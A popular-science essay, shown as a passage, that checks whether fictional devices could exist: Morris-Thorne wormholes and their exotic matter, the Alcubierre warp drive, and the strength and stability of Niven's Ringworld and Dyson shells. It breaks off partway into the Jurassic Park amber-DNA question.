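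Einstein's equations connect the geometry of space and time to the energy, pressure and tension of whatever is there. Physicists usually choose a kind of matter, such as the material of a neutron star, and solve for the geometry. Morris and Thorne instead chose a geometry that suited the traveller and used the equations to find the matter it would require.

Because of this reversal, the fact that a wormhole solves Einstein's equations is only weak evidence that it is physically possible. Almost any smooth geometry solves them if we can assume whatever matter it requires. Gödel's universe is a stronger case, since its matter is ordinary and only its cosmological constant has an unusual value. Whether a wormhole is possible depends almost entirely on whether the required matter could exist.

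### The wormhole in the exam paper

Morris and Thorne's simplest example comes from the final exam of a relativity course that Thorne taught in autumn 1985. Most of the students could work out its properties, but very few noticed that it was a wormhole. Its metric, the formula for the separation ds between two nearby events, is

ds² = −c²dt² + dl² + (b₀² + l²)(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²)

Here t is time, c is the speed of light, and θ and φ fix a position on a sphere, much as latitude and longitude do. The coordinate l is the distance along the tunnel from the throat, positive on one side and negative on the other. In ordinary space, a sphere at distance l from a centre has a circumference of 2πl, which shrinks to zero at the centre. Here the circumference is 2π√(b₀² + l²), which shrinks to 2πb₀ at the throat and then grows again on the far side. The time term has no factor that varies with l, so clocks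 run at the same rate everywhere and there is no horizon. Morris and Thorne suspected that someone had already studied such simple solutions, and Homer Ellis and Kirill Bronnikov had each published this one in 1973.

Einstein's equations then give the energy density that would produce this geometry:

energy density = −(c⁴ / 8πG) × b₀² / (b₀² + l²)²

where G is the gravitational constant. Every factor after the minus sign is positive, so the energy density is negative everywhere, and most negative at the throat. All familiar matter has a positive energy density. The material must also pull along the tunnel with a tension that is as large as the energy density is negative.

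The tension at the throat is c⁴/8πGb₀² for every wormhole of Morris and Thorne's type, whatever its shape elsewhere. They compare it with the pressure at the centre of the heaviest neutron stars, which it equals when the throat is about 20 kilometres around. The total in the table's fourth row comes from adding up the exam wormhole's energy density over all space. The last row comes from limiting the tidal difference in acceleration across a two-metre body to one Earth gravity.

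| Circumference of the throat | 20 km | 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ (circumference / 2π) | 3.2 km | 0.32 km |
| Tension at the throat (pascals) | 4.8 × 10³⁵ | 4.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Compared with the centre of the heaviest neutron stars | about the same | about 100 times |
| Total negative energy, as a mass | 3.4 Suns | 0.34 Suns |
| Highest comfortable speed at the throat | 7 km/s | 0.7 km/s |

A narrower throat needs stronger material but less of it. According to Cramer's *NASA Goes FTL Part 1* (1994), Morris spoke of a negative energy of perhaps one Jupiter mass at a NASA workshop in May 1994. The exam wormhole would need that much for a throat just under two metres wide.

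The exam wormhole would be excellent transport. At the comfortable speed, a ship could travel from 100 throat radii away on one side to 100 throat radii away on the other in a minute and a half. The passengers would still need protection from the wormhole's material, so either it must barely interact with human bodies or a tube through the middle must keep it out. Morris and Thorne think Sagan chose the tube.

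### Exotic matter

Other shapes of wormhole can have a positive energy density for someone at rest in the throat, but they don't escape the problem. Morris and Thorne describe the shape of the tunnel with a function b(r), where r is the circumference divided by 2π. If b′ is the slope of this function at the throat, Einstein's equations give

energy density at the throat = b′ × tension at the throat

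For a tunnel to widen away from its throat, b′ must be less than 1, and in the exam wormhole it is −1. This condition means that the tension must exceed the energy density in every such wormhole. Morris and Thorne call material with this property exotic.

No known material comes close. In *What exactly is a 'wormhole'?*, William Hiscock points out that the energy density of a stretched rubber band is about 10¹⁴ times its tension. Most of this energy comes from the rubber's mass, by E = mc².

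The excess tension also means that somebody will always measure a negative energy density. A traveller who passes through the throat at speed v measures

(energy density at rest − (v/c)² × tension) / (1 − v²/c²)

If the energy density at rest is half the tension, anyone moving faster than about 71% of the speed of light measures a negative energy density. This breaks the weak energy condition, the rule that no observer measures a negative energy density. It also breaks the less demanding null energy condition, the rule that the energy density plus the pressure in any direction is at least zero, with tension counting as negative pressure. Until the early 1970s most physicists regarded the weak condition as almost sacred, and important theorems about black holes and the early universe rely on such conditions.

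The physicist Don Page gave Morris and Thorne an argument that also applies to wormholes that aren't spherical or that change over time. A bundle of light rays entering one mouth narrows on its way in and spreads out on its way out. The gravity of ordinary matter only bends rays together, so something inside the wormhole must push them apart, which requires negative energy.

Morris and Thorne did not rule out exotic matter, whose tension must exceed its energy density. An electric field along the tunnel comes close, with a tension exactly equal to its energy density. They also noted that physicists believed pressure could never exceed a third of the energy density until Yakov Zel'dovich described a counterexample in 1961. Some people objected that waves in exotic matter would travel faster than light, since waves on a string travel at the square root of tension over density. Morris and Thorne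 replied that this formula need not give the speed of a signal, which depends on how the material responds to disturbances.

### How much negative energy quantum theory allows

Quantum fields can have negative energy density. In the Casimir effect, two metal plates very close together lower the energy density between them below that of empty space. If the plates are a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the energy density is about −0.0004 joules per cubic metre. The throat of the 20-kilometre wormhole needs a negative energy density about 10³⁹ times as large.

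Quantum theory also limits how long negative energy can last. In 1996 Ford and Roman, in *Quantum Field Theory Constrains Traversable Wormhole Geometries*, applied such a limit to wormholes. For an observer who averages the energy density over a time t,

average energy density ≥ −3ħ / (32π²c³t⁴)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Doubling the time cuts the permitted negative energy by a factor of 16. The proof assumes flat space, but curved space looks flat over a short enough time, so Ford and Roman applied it over about 1% of the time light takes to cross a distance b₀.

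For the 20-kilometre wormhole this is about a ten-millionth of a second. The limit then allows roughly −3 × 10⁻³⁴ joules per cubic metre, while the throat needs −4.8 × 10³⁵, about 10⁶⁹ times as much. As the wormhole shrinks, the permitted amount grows faster than the required amount, but the two meet only when b₀ is about 10⁻³¹ metres. That is about 10,000 times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect quantum effects to dominate gravity.

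Another of Morris and Thorne's designs confines the exotic matter to a thin layer around the throat. Ford and Roman found that for a throat with a radius of one metre, this layer could be at most about a millionth of a proton's radius thick. Even for a throat the size of a galaxy, it could be no thicker than about ten protons.

Ford and Roman admitted several loopholes. They derived their limit for one simple kind of field and argued that others would behave similarly, but were unsure about fields that interact strongly. Many fields together could supply more negative energy, though a one-metre throat would take about 10⁶² of them. The limit also doesn't apply over times longer than light takes to cross a gap between plates, which is why the Casimir effect can last. Morris, Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever had designed a wormhole around this effect in 1988, and their design is consistent with the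 limit. Its throat has a radius equal to the Earth's distance from the Sun and contains two charged plates about a hundredth of an atom's width apart. Travellers would need trapdoors in the plates, and the cosmic microwave background would reach about 10²³ degrees as it fell in.

Kuhfittig's *Static and dynamic traversable wormhole geometries satisfying the Ford-Roman constraints* constructs a wide class of wormholes that obey the Ford-Roman limits. A 2016 review, *From the Flamm-Einstein-Rosen bridge to the modern renaissance of traversable wormholes*, adds that the limits apply only if quantum fields supply the exotic matter. The limits therefore don't prove that wormholes are impossible. But avoiding them would require another source of exotic matter, and nobody has found one.

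### A wormhole that takes the long way round

The most convincing wormholes so far don't provide a shortcut. Maldacena, Milekhin and Popov (2018), in *Traversable wormholes in four dimensions*, begin with two black holes of opposite magnetic charge, each with almost as much charge as its mass allows. Such black holes have very long throats, which they join into a tunnel. Magnetic field lines run in through one mouth, out through the other and back through the space outside, forming closed loops. Massless charged particles can move along these loops, and their fields have negative energy there, much as fields do between Casimir plates. This negative energy holds the tunnel open. Each type of particle acts like many separate fields, one for each unit of magnetic charge, so the wormhole doesn't need a huge number of particle types.

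The Standard Model has all these ingredients, but its charged particles behave as if they had no mass only over distances shorter than about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a thousandth of the width of a proton. The whole wormhole, including the distance between its mouths, must therefore be smaller than that.

Maldacena and Milekhin (2020), in *Humanly traversable wormholes*, then asked what a wormhole would need for a person to pass through it. They added a "dark sector", a set of unseen fields that affect ordinary matter only through gravity, and a fifth dimension from an existing proposal by Lisa Randall and Raman Sundrum. Gravity experiments allow this dimension to curve on a scale of up to 50 micrometres. Keeping the tidal forces below 20 Earth gravities requires mouths with a radius of about 15,000 kilometres, which gives each a mass of roughly 10,000 Suns.

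A traveller would fall through the wormhole in about a sixth of a second while around 10,000 years passed outside, although light would reach Vega in 25 years. Anything with a mass above about five million tonnes would collapse the wormhole into two black holes. In the middle, the traveller would move so fast that a single photon of the microwave background could be dangerous, so the wormhole would have to be refrigerated. The dark sector would also have to be colder than about 10⁻²² degrees above absolute zero. Maldacena and Milekhin point out that radiation from stars would warm it far beyond that, so their solution fits a cold, empty universe much better than ours.

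The delay follows from a rule that physicists expect to hold in quantum theory generally, though they have proved it only for flat space. Under this rule, the average energy along a light ray can't be negative if the ray takes the fastest route between every two points on its path. If a wormhole is a shortcut, the fastest ray goes through the tunnel, so the tunnel can't have the negative energy it needs. The rule doesn't apply to the ray through the tunnel if the outside route is faster. Even the 1988 design with the Casimir plates would break the rule if its mouths were far apart.

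A wormhole that provided a shortcut would also allow time travel. If one mouth moved at high speed, less time would pass there than at the other, and a traveller could eventually come out before going in. Stephen Hawking calculated that quantum fluctuations would grow without limit just as this became possible and would probably destroy the wormhole. The same physics that appears to allow wormholes therefore also appears to rule out the shortcut that *Contact* needs.

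### Wormholes in 2025 and 2026

Physicists still study the magnetic wormhole, for instance in *Echoes of the Maldacena-Milekhin-Popov traversable wormhole* (2025). In ordinary general relativity, the requirement that Morris and Thorne found in 1988 hasn't changed. *Casimir-like wormholes* (2026) derives it again, showing that the null energy condition must fail at the throat of any wormhole that widens. *Traversable Wormholes Supported by Conformally Coupled Scalar Fields in D ≥ 4* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the wormholes it studies and notes that the Casimir effect produces only very small amounts of exotic matter.

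Many recent proposals change the theory of gravity instead. *Traversable Wormholes with Non-Exotic Matter* (2026) adds terms to Einstein's equations that depend on how sharply space curves and how the curvature varies. These terms can replace exotic matter, so the actual matter may obey the null energy condition. Such a wormhole is possible in the altered theory, but concluding that it is physically possible would require evidence for the extra terms. Not every alteration helps. *Can wormhole spacetimes in Unimodular Gravity be supported by ordinary matter?* (2026) gives a general proof that ordinary matter can't support wormholes in unimodular gravity, a close relative of Einstein's theory that treats the cosmological constant differently.

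*Traversable Wormholes induced by polytropic n=1 energy density* (2026) describes traversable wormholes as mathematically consistent solutions that generally require a violation of the energy conditions or something with the same effect, which quantum fields or modified gravity might provide.

### The warp drive

In 1994 Miguel Alcubierre used the same backward method on another science fiction device. Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, imagined a bubble that contracts space in front of a ship and expands it behind. With time measured so that the speed of light is 1, the metric is

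ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

where v is the bubble's speed along x, and f is a function that is 1 inside the bubble and 0 far outside. A ship that moves with the bubble has dx = v dt, so the bracket vanishes and ds² = −dt². The ship's clock therefore keeps pace with clocks at home, and its crew feels no acceleration, whatever the value of v. Since light inside the bubble moves along with it, the ship never overtakes a light ray beside it, even if it reaches Vega in an hour.

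In the same units, with G also set to 1, the required energy density is

−(1/8π) × (v²ρ² / 4r²) × (df/dr)²

where r is the distance from the centre of the bubble and ρ is the distance from the line of travel. All the variable quantities are squared, so the result is never positive. The negative energy forms a ring in the wall of the bubble, where f changes. A slow bubble needs it too, so the demand for exotic matter doesn't come only from going faster than light.

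Pfenning and Ford, in *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"* (1997), applied the quantum limits and found that the wall of a bubble moving at around the speed of light could be at most a few hundred Planck lengths thick. A thinner wall requires more total energy. A bubble with a radius of 100 metres would need negative energy equivalent to about 6 × 10⁶² kilograms, ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. If the wall could be one metre thick, the bubble would need the equivalent of only a fraction of the Sun's mass.

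*On the (im)possibility of warp bubbles* describes a way to greatly reduce the total energy required by making the outside of the bubble microscopic and putting the ship in a large pocket of space within it. The energy is still negative.

Several physicists have since proposed designs that they claim need no negative energy. In 2021, Erik Lentz proposed a bubble that he claimed could travel faster than light using only positive energy. But a theorem by Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser implies that such drives violate the energy conditions. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) notes the apparent contradiction, computes the energy density of Lentz's geometry numerically, and finds that the geometry violates the weak energy condition.

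The weak energy condition must hold for every observer. Lentz had argued that the energy is positive for observers who fall freely through the bubble in one particular way. As with Morris and Thorne's fast traveller, a positive result for one group would not have settled the question for the rest. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) develops a check that doesn't depend on the choice of observers, and reports that others have found the energy negative even for the observers Lentz chose.

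*Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution* (2024), by Jared Fuchs, Christopher Helmerich and colleagues, describes a more modest warp drive, whose bubble sits inside a shell of positive-energy matter and moves at a constant speed below that of light. This may be a genuine solution with reasonable matter, but the shell is very heavy and has no means of speeding up, so it offers little advantage over a rocket. Ken Olum had already shown in 1998, under fairly general assumptions, that faster-than-light travel requires negative energy.

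The newest papers mostly make narrower claims. The word "predominantly" in the title of *A warp drive with predominantly positive invariant energy density* (2025) means that some of the energy is not positive. *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (2026) proves that a broad class of models, including Alcubierre's, violates either the weak energy condition or the strong one, which says roughly that gravity attracts. Violating the strong condition would be much less serious, because the cosmological constant that drives the accelerating expansion of the universe violates it too.

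### Could one exist, and could anyone make it?

Even if exotic matter existed in the right amounts, a wormhole might not last. Without a theory of how that matter behaves, Morris and Thorne could not calculate whether their wormhole would be stable, but they suggested that an advanced civilization might monitor it and correct any instability. Sagan included the same worry in his novel, where the physicist Eda speculates about a feedback system that monitors the tunnel.

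Making a wormhole is a separate problem, because it means giving space a hole it didn't have before. In general relativity such a change probably produces a singularity, a place where the theory breaks down. The laws of physics might allow wormholes to exist but not allow one to form in a universe that has none. Morris and Thorne imagined a civilization pulling a wormhole out of the foam of tiny tunnels that space may contain at the Planck length and enlarging it, though they stressed the word "imagine". Maldacena and Milekhin offer no way to form theirs either, and in *Contact* the builders are an ancient civilization that has disappeared.

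Alcubierre's trip has a similar gap, since the bubble appears around the ship when needed. Katy Clough, Tim Dietrich and Sebastian Khan have simulated what happens if whatever holds a bubble together fails, and found that the collapse would send out a burst of gravitational waves, but their simulation begins with a bubble that already exists.

Nobody would need to make a wormhole if the early universe had left some behind. At the 1994 workshop, Morris, Cramer and others worked out how astronomers might find one. A mouth that had lost enough mass to the other mouth would have negative mass, and would bend light outward instead of inward. If it passed in front of a star, the star would brighten, vanish, brighten again and return to normal. In 2013, Ryuichi Takahashi and Hideki Asada looked for a related sign, double images of quasars, which are the bright cores of distant galaxies. They found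 none that pointed to a wormhole among about 50,000 quasars, but the search covered only throats with radii from about 30 to 30,000 light years.

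## Larry Niven's Ringworld: the strength and stability of an imagined structure

The structure in Larry Niven's novel *Ringworld* (1970) is an enormous piece of engineering that requires no negative energy or shortcut through space. Readers could therefore check it as an engineer checks a bridge, by calculating whether the material can bear the load and whether the structure will stay in place.

The Ringworld is a solid ring around a sunlike star, with a radius of about 150 million kilometres, roughly that of the Earth's orbit. The ring is 1.6 million kilometres wide, and people live on its inner face, which has about three million times the surface area of the Earth. Walls along both edges keep the air in. The ring turns once in about nine days, which presses its inhabitants against the floor with 99% of Earth's gravity.

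Niven's readers began checking the book at once. Some of the mistakes they found were trivial. In the first printing, the hero prolongs his birthday by teleporting eastward around the Earth, which would shorten it. Niven reversed the direction in later printings. Other mistakes were harder to fix. A high-school class in Florida worked out that rain would wash the ring's topsoil into the seas within a few thousand years. At the 1971 World Science Fiction Convention in Boston, students from MIT chanted "The Ringworld is unstable!" Checking by readers, like checking by a specialist, can make a story stronger evidence, but in this case it mostly counted against the ring.

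### How strong the floor must be

Anything that moves in a circle needs a force to keep turning it inward. The Sun's gravity does this for the Earth, which moves at 30 kilometres per second. To produce Earth-like gravity at the same distance, the ring's speed v must be

v = √(gR) = √(9.81 × 1.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁶ metres per second

where g is the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface and R is the radius of the ring. This is about 1,200 kilometres per second, or 40 times the Earth's speed. The star's gravity supplies only about 1/1,650 of the inward force that the ring needs at this speed, so nearly all of it has to come from tension in the ring itself. Niven recalled that somebody in a Philadelphia audience described the ring as a suspension bridge with no endpoints.

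To find the tension, take a short piece of the ring that spans a small angle θ. If the ring has density ρ and a cross-section of area A, the piece has mass ρARθ and needs an inward force of ρARθ × v²/R, which is ρAv²θ. The neighbouring pieces pull on its two ends. Because the ring curves, these two pulls point in slightly different directions, and together they produce an inward force of σAθ, where σ is the tension per unit area. Setting the two forces equal gives

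σ/ρ = v² = gR

The area A has cancelled out, so making the floor thicker doesn't help, because its weight increases in the same proportion as its strength. The Ringworld instead needs a material whose strength divided by its density is about 1.5 × 10⁹ kilonewton-metres per kilogram (kN·m/kg).

*Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (McInnes, 2025) gives a figure of 5.7 × 10⁴ for graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms and one of the strongest materials ever measured. Graphene is therefore about 26,000 times too weak for the Ringworld. In constant Earth gravity, a hanging steel cable would snap under its own weight at a length of about 5 kilometres, and a graphene one at about 5,900 kilometres. A cable of the Ringworld's material would have to reach 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, without breaking.

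Comparing strengths without dividing by density can understate how far real materials fall short of what the ring needs. In *Physics in Science Fiction*, de Jong of the University of Victoria calculated that the ring's material would be under a stress of 194 trillion pascals. Carbon nanotubes have a measured strength of 62 billion pascals, so they seem to be about 3,000 times too weak. But de Jong gives the ring a density of 146 kilograms per cubic metre, about that of balsa wood. Nanotubes are roughly ten times as dense, so a ring made of them would be under roughly ten times the stress.

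### Why no chemical material can close the gap

No chemically bonded material could have a strength-to-density ratio 26,000 times that of graphene. A chemical bond breaks after stretching by a modest fraction of its length, so the greatest pull it can bear, multiplied by its length, roughly equals the energy needed to break it. A material's strength divided by its density is therefore at most a few times its bond energy per kilogram.

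Pulling a carbon atom out of graphite takes about 7.4 electronvolts, equivalent to 6 × 10⁴ kN·m/kg. The close match with graphene's measured strength is partly luck, but it shows that graphene is already near the limit for carbon. For a carbon Ringworld, the corresponding figure would be about 180,000 electronvolts per atom.

Other elements can't do much better. Bonds come from the outer electrons of atoms, and the electron's mass and charge, together with Planck's constant, limit bond energies to a few electronvolts. Even a hypothetical material with 13.6 electronvolts of bonding for every atom of hydrogen, the lightest element, would be over a thousand times too weak. That much bonding is a very generous assumption, because 13.6 electronvolts is enough to tear the electron out of a hydrogen atom altogether.

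Niven's ring is made of scrith, an invented substance about as strong as the force that holds atomic nuclei together. On energy alone this would be enough, since nuclear binding provides about 8 million electronvolts per particle, about 500 times what the ring needs. But the nuclear force reaches only about the width of a proton, and nuclei repel one another electrically. Beyond a few hundred particles, nuclei fall apart. Neutron stars contain far larger amounts of nuclear matter, but gravity holds it together, and a piece would explode if removed. No known law rules out a substance like scrith outright, but nothing we know positively supports its possibility, so it is not empirically possible in Norton's sense.

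The strength calculation rules out a ring held together by its own tension, but the inward force could come from something else. Paul Birch, a British engineer, proposed in 1982 that a fast-moving ring around the Earth could support stationary structures with magnets. For the Ringworld, the spinning floor would push outward against a second ring that doesn't spin, and the star's gravity would pull that ring inward. Because the star's gravity is so weak at that distance, the second ring would need about 1,650 times the mass of the floor. Niven's floor has about the mass of Jupiter, so the second ring would have over one and a half times the mass of the Sun, which is more than the mass of the Ringworld's own star.

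### A shell that does not spin

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star to use all of the light, and that astronomers could look for the infrared heat it would give off. People came to call this a Dyson sphere and often pictured a solid shell. In reply to letters about his paper, Dyson wrote that a solid shell or ring around a star was mechanically impossible, and that he had meant a swarm of objects on separate orbits.

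A shell that doesn't spin needs far less strength than the Ringworld. It only has to resist the star's gravity, which squeezes it inward, and because it curves in two directions, the load is half what it would be in a stationary ring. The required strength divided by density is

σ/ρ = GM/2R

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the star. For a shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance, this is about 4.4 × 10⁵ kN·m/kg. The table compares it with three spinning rings that have Earth-like gravity.

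| Structure | Radius | Strength ÷ density (kN·m/kg) | Compared with graphene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring from the *Halo* video games | 5,000 km | 4.9 × 10⁴ | 0.9 times |
| Ring that turns once a day, like the Orbitals in Iain M. Banks's novels | 1.9 million km | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 320 times |
| Dyson shell, not spinning | 150 million km | 4.4 × 10⁵ | 8 times |
| Ringworld | 150 million km | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 26,000 times |

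The strength a spinning ring needs grows in proportion to its radius. Dyson once asked Niven why the engineers hadn't built a lot of little ringworlds instead of a big one. Little rings would need less strength, which is a good reason to prefer them. But even the *Halo* ring would work only in theory. The graphene figure comes from flawless flakes a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and the ring would have to support soil, water and air as well as itself. The air alone would weigh about ten tonnes per square metre.

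The figure for the Dyson shell looks promising, but thin shells under compression usually buckle before they are crushed, as an empty drink can does when somebody steps on it. The standard formula for a thin sphere implies that a shell with the stiffness of graphene would need to be thicker than its own radius to avoid buckling, so no thin shell would hold by itself. McInnes speculates that sensors and motors throughout the shell could correct each dent before it grew. They would have plenty of time, because a dent would spread at about the speed of sound in graphene, roughly 20 kilometres per second, while the warning signals would travel at the speed of light. This might prevent buckling, but the material would still have to be eight times as strong as graphene.

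Such a shell would also be a poor place to live. Its own gravity cancels out everywhere inside it, so the star would pull anyone standing on the inner surface off it. Spinning the shell would press people against the surface near its equator, but that part would then need to be as strong as the Ringworld.

### Why a nudge grows

The MIT students' complaint goes back to James Clerk Maxwell. In an 1856 essay on Saturn's rings, he showed that a uniform rigid ring around a planet is unstable, so the rings could not be solid. They are made of countless separate pieces.

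When the ring is exactly centred on the star, the pulls on all its parts cancel. If something pushes the ring slightly to one side, the star pulls the nearer side more strongly and draws it closer still. Two equally narrow wedges drawn from the star in opposite directions, one toward the nearer side and one toward the farther, each cut off a length of ring proportional to its distance d from the star. Gravity weakens as 1/d², so the pull on each piece is proportional to 1/d.

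For a small displacement x, the ring accelerates away from its central position at

a = GMx/2R³

The acceleration is proportional to the displacement, so the displacement grows exponentially. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, it doubles about every 57 days. A ring that started one kilometre off centre would hit its star in a little over four years, and one that started a metre off centre would take about six. The ring's spin doesn't help, because a uniform ring has the same shape and weight distribution however far it has turned.

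The same drawing shows why a shell behaves differently. A narrow cone cuts off an area of shell proportional to d², which exactly offsets gravity's weakening with distance. The pulls on opposite sides therefore always cancel, as Isaac Newton proved, and the star exerts no overall force on the shell wherever the star sits inside it. With no force to bring it back to centre, the shell would drift at a steady speed after the smallest nudge until it hit the star.

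### Niven's repair

Niven based the plot of his sequel, *The Ringworld Engineers* (1980), on the instability that the students had complained about. In the sequel, the ring has jets along its rim to push it back whenever it drifts off center, but the inhabitants have removed most of them to use as starship engines, and the ring is sliding toward its star.

This is a fair repair, because instability rules out only a ring that nobody steers, just as a bicycle that would fall over on its own stays up with a rider. The first novel had not said whether anything corrected the ring's position, so the second could add that detail.

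The sooner the jets act, the less thrust they need. The acceleration formula implies that a ring with the mass of Jupiter, one kilometre off centre, needs a push equal to the thrust of about a billion Saturn V rockets, the type that took astronauts to the Moon. At one metre off centre, a million would be enough. No law of physics forbids either thrust. In the sequel, the ring is still made of scrith, so the strength problem remains.

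### Two bodies instead of one

Maxwell's argument assumes that the ring surrounds one body and that no other body affects it. McInnes considered two bodies, such as two stars or a star and a planet, orbiting each other in circles. He assumed that the ring or shell is rigid, that its mass is negligible, and that the ring always lies in the plane of the orbit.

A shell around the smaller body is the simpler case. By Newton's theorem, it feels no pull from the body inside it, only the pull of the larger body outside. The shell and the smaller body therefore fall around the larger one together, for the same reason that Galileo's stones fall together. To see whether this arrangement survives a nudge, McInnes worked in a frame that rotates with the two bodies. Let μ be the smaller body's share of the total mass. A small displacement within the plane of the orbit changes with time as e^(λt), where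 λ must satisfy

λ⁴ + (1 + μ)λ² + μ(3 − 2μ) = 0

The displacement stays small only if both solutions for λ² are negative real numbers. The coefficients are positive, so this happens as long as the solutions are real, which requires

(1 + μ)² − 4μ(3 − 2μ) = (1 − μ)(1 − 9μ) > 0

The shell is therefore stable if μ is less than 1/9, whatever the shell's size. McInnes found that a shell around the larger body is always unstable.

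In the rotating frame, the shell is like a ball at the top of a hill, where moving in any direction within the orbital plane takes it downhill. It is stable because the Coriolis force, which acts on anything moving in a rotating frame, bends its path so that it circles the summit. Jupiter's Trojan asteroids keep their places in the same way. This stability is less secure than that of a ball at the bottom of a valley, because a slow loss of energy through friction can make the circles widen.

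A ring is harder to stabilize, since the body inside it still pulls it off centre as Maxwell described. That pull must be weak compared with the effects of the orbit. McInnes found numerically that a ring around the smaller body can be stable only if μ is below 0.0044, and then only for some ring sizes. In his simulation, a ring that started out of place by a thousandth of the distance between the two bodies was still close to its starting point after about 16 orbits.

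For the Sun and Saturn, μ is about 0.0003, and the ring's radius must be between 0.14 and 0.67 of the distance between them. The smallest stable ring around Saturn would therefore be larger than Earth's orbit.

### What the new result changes

Dyson's and the students' objections assumed that the structure is uniform and rigid, surrounds a single body, and isn't steered. Niven dropped the last assumption. Maxwell had already considered a non-uniform ring and found that a weight fixed to the ring could stabilize it, though the weight would need to be about four and a half times as heavy as the ring. McInnes kept the ring uniform and unsteered but added a second body. The older calculations were correct, but they don't support the conclusion some people drew, that no rigid ring or shell could ever be stable.

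This does not help Niven's ring, because its star has no companion. If the same ring were placed around the smaller of two stars, and that star had the mass of the Sun, the companion would need at least 226 times that mass, about as much as the heaviest known stars. At that minimum mass, the ring's radius must be 0.464 of the distance between the two bodies, which would put the companion only 2.2 times as far from the ring's star as the Earth is from the Sun. Such a star gives off millions of times as much light as the Sun, so a black hole would be a better companion for the ring's inhabitants.

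A shell is easier to accommodate. A red dwarf with a tenth of the Sun's mass, orbiting a Sun-like star, has 1/11 of the pair's total mass, which is just under the limit. McInnes also mentions shells around planets and moons.

None of this affects the strength calculation, and McInnes sets material limits aside when working out stability. A stable ring could avoid most of the tension by turning only as fast as an object in free orbit at that distance, but people on it would be weightless. If it turned fast enough to imitate Earth's gravity, it would need the same impossible material.

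### Mirrors that hover over a star

*Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) applies the same approach to structures held up by starlight. One is the stellar engine that the Russian engineer Leonid Shkadov proposed in 1987, a huge mirror that hovers on one side of a star. Light pressure pushes the mirror away while gravity pulls the two together, so the light slowly moves both. To hover near the Sun, a perfect mirror must weigh about 1.5 grams per square metre, roughly a fiftieth as much as office paper.

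If the mirror is a uniform disc, it is always unstable. When it drifts toward the star, gravity grows more than the push of the light, and the mirror falls in. When it drifts away, the push of the light exceeds gravity, and the mirror escapes. McInnes showed that putting nearly all the mass in a ring around the edge makes the mirror stable. As the ring drifts toward the star, the pulls on its opposite sides increasingly cancel, so gravity grows less than the push of the light, and the light pushes the mirror back out. When the mirror drifts away, gravity exceeds the push of the light and pulls it back.

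This works only if the mirror's height above the star is more than about 0.71 times the mirror's radius. Below that height, the star pulls the ring sideways, as in Maxwell's case. At best, such an engine would change the Sun's speed by about 7 metres per second in a million years.

McInnes also considered a Dyson bubble, a cloud of many small mirrors that hover around a star without orbiting it. Light pressure and gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, so a single mirror that balances at one distance balances at every distance, and nothing stops it from drifting. In a dense cloud, the inner mirrors shade the outer ones, so a mirror that drifts outward gets less light and falls back. The cloud's own gravity also helps, but light that scatters around inside the cloud could push the outermost mirrors away. As a star like the Sun slowly brightens with age, it would blow a thin bubble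 away, but a dense one would expand and settle at a new distance.

Strength also matters for the mirrors. Gravity pulls the edge of a large flat mirror partly inward along its surface, and a thin film can't resist being squeezed. McInnes found that a spinning disc could avoid this stress if its reflectivity and weight varied from the centre to the edge. A perfectly reflecting disc could avoid it only if its pieces moved independently, which would make it a swarm like Dyson's.

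McInnes did this work partly for astronomers who look for signs of other civilizations, since structures that need no steering might outlast their builders. Unusual infrared light from a star much less massive than its companion would be consistent with a stable shell. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars for the heat that Dyson had predicted and found seven candidates, all red dwarfs. Other astronomers soon found radio sources near three of them, which suggests that the heat comes from dusty galaxies far behind the stars.

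## Jurassic Park: whether DNA could survive from the age of dinosaurs

Some imagined things fail only because too much time has passed. In Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), a company clones dinosaurs for a theme park, using DNA from insects that drank dinosaur blood and then got stuck in tree resin, which hardened into amber. All dinosaurs except birds died out 66 million years ago, so the plan depends on how fast DNA breaks down.

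### The steps in Crichton's plan

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as letters. The full sequence of letters is an organism's genome. Crichton's plan makes four separate claims:

- Insects got stuck in resin soon after biting dinosaurs.
- The DNA in the blood has lasted until now.
- Geneticists can fill the gaps in it with DNA from living animals.
- An embryo can grow in a substitute egg.

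The plan needs all four, so it can be no more probable than the weakest of them.

The claim about insects is fairly safe if it includes other bloodsuckers, such as ticks. In 2017 Enrique Peñalver and colleagues described a tick clinging to a dinosaur's feather in 99-million-year-old amber from Myanmar. The amber in the 1993 film comes from a mine in the Dominican Republic, where amber formed roughly 15 to 20 million years ago, long after tyrannosaurs died out. The film could have avoided this mistake by choosing a mine with older amber.

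Substitute eggs have a real precedent. Margaret Perry reported in 1988 that she had raised chicks from single-celled embryos to hatching outside the hen, partly in the shells of other eggs. But her embryos came from ordinary fertilized hen's eggs. Crichton's geneticists start with DNA, so they also need a living egg cell that can develop with a dinosaur's genome, and nobody knows whether any living species could supply one.

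Filling the gaps is hard because ancient DNA comes in short pieces, and geneticists can usually place a piece only by comparing it with a relative's genome. One team sequenced DNA from the bones of two moa, extinct flightless birds from New Zealand. The bones were less than 8,000 years old, yet the team could match fewer than 38,000 of about 35 million sequences to the ostrich genome. Most of the rest probably came from microbes. Crichton's geneticists patch their dinosaurs partly with frog DNA, although birds and crocodiles are much closer relatives. He needed frogs for the plot because some can change sex, which lets a park full of female dinosaurs breed.

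### The weevil in Lebanese amber

Crichton took the idea about amber from research by the entomologist George Poinar and others. In 1992 Poinar's team reported DNA from a stingless bee in Dominican amber. On 10 June 1993, the day before the film opened in American cinemas, Raúl Cano, Poinar and colleagues reported DNA from a weevil in Lebanese amber 120 to 135 million years old.

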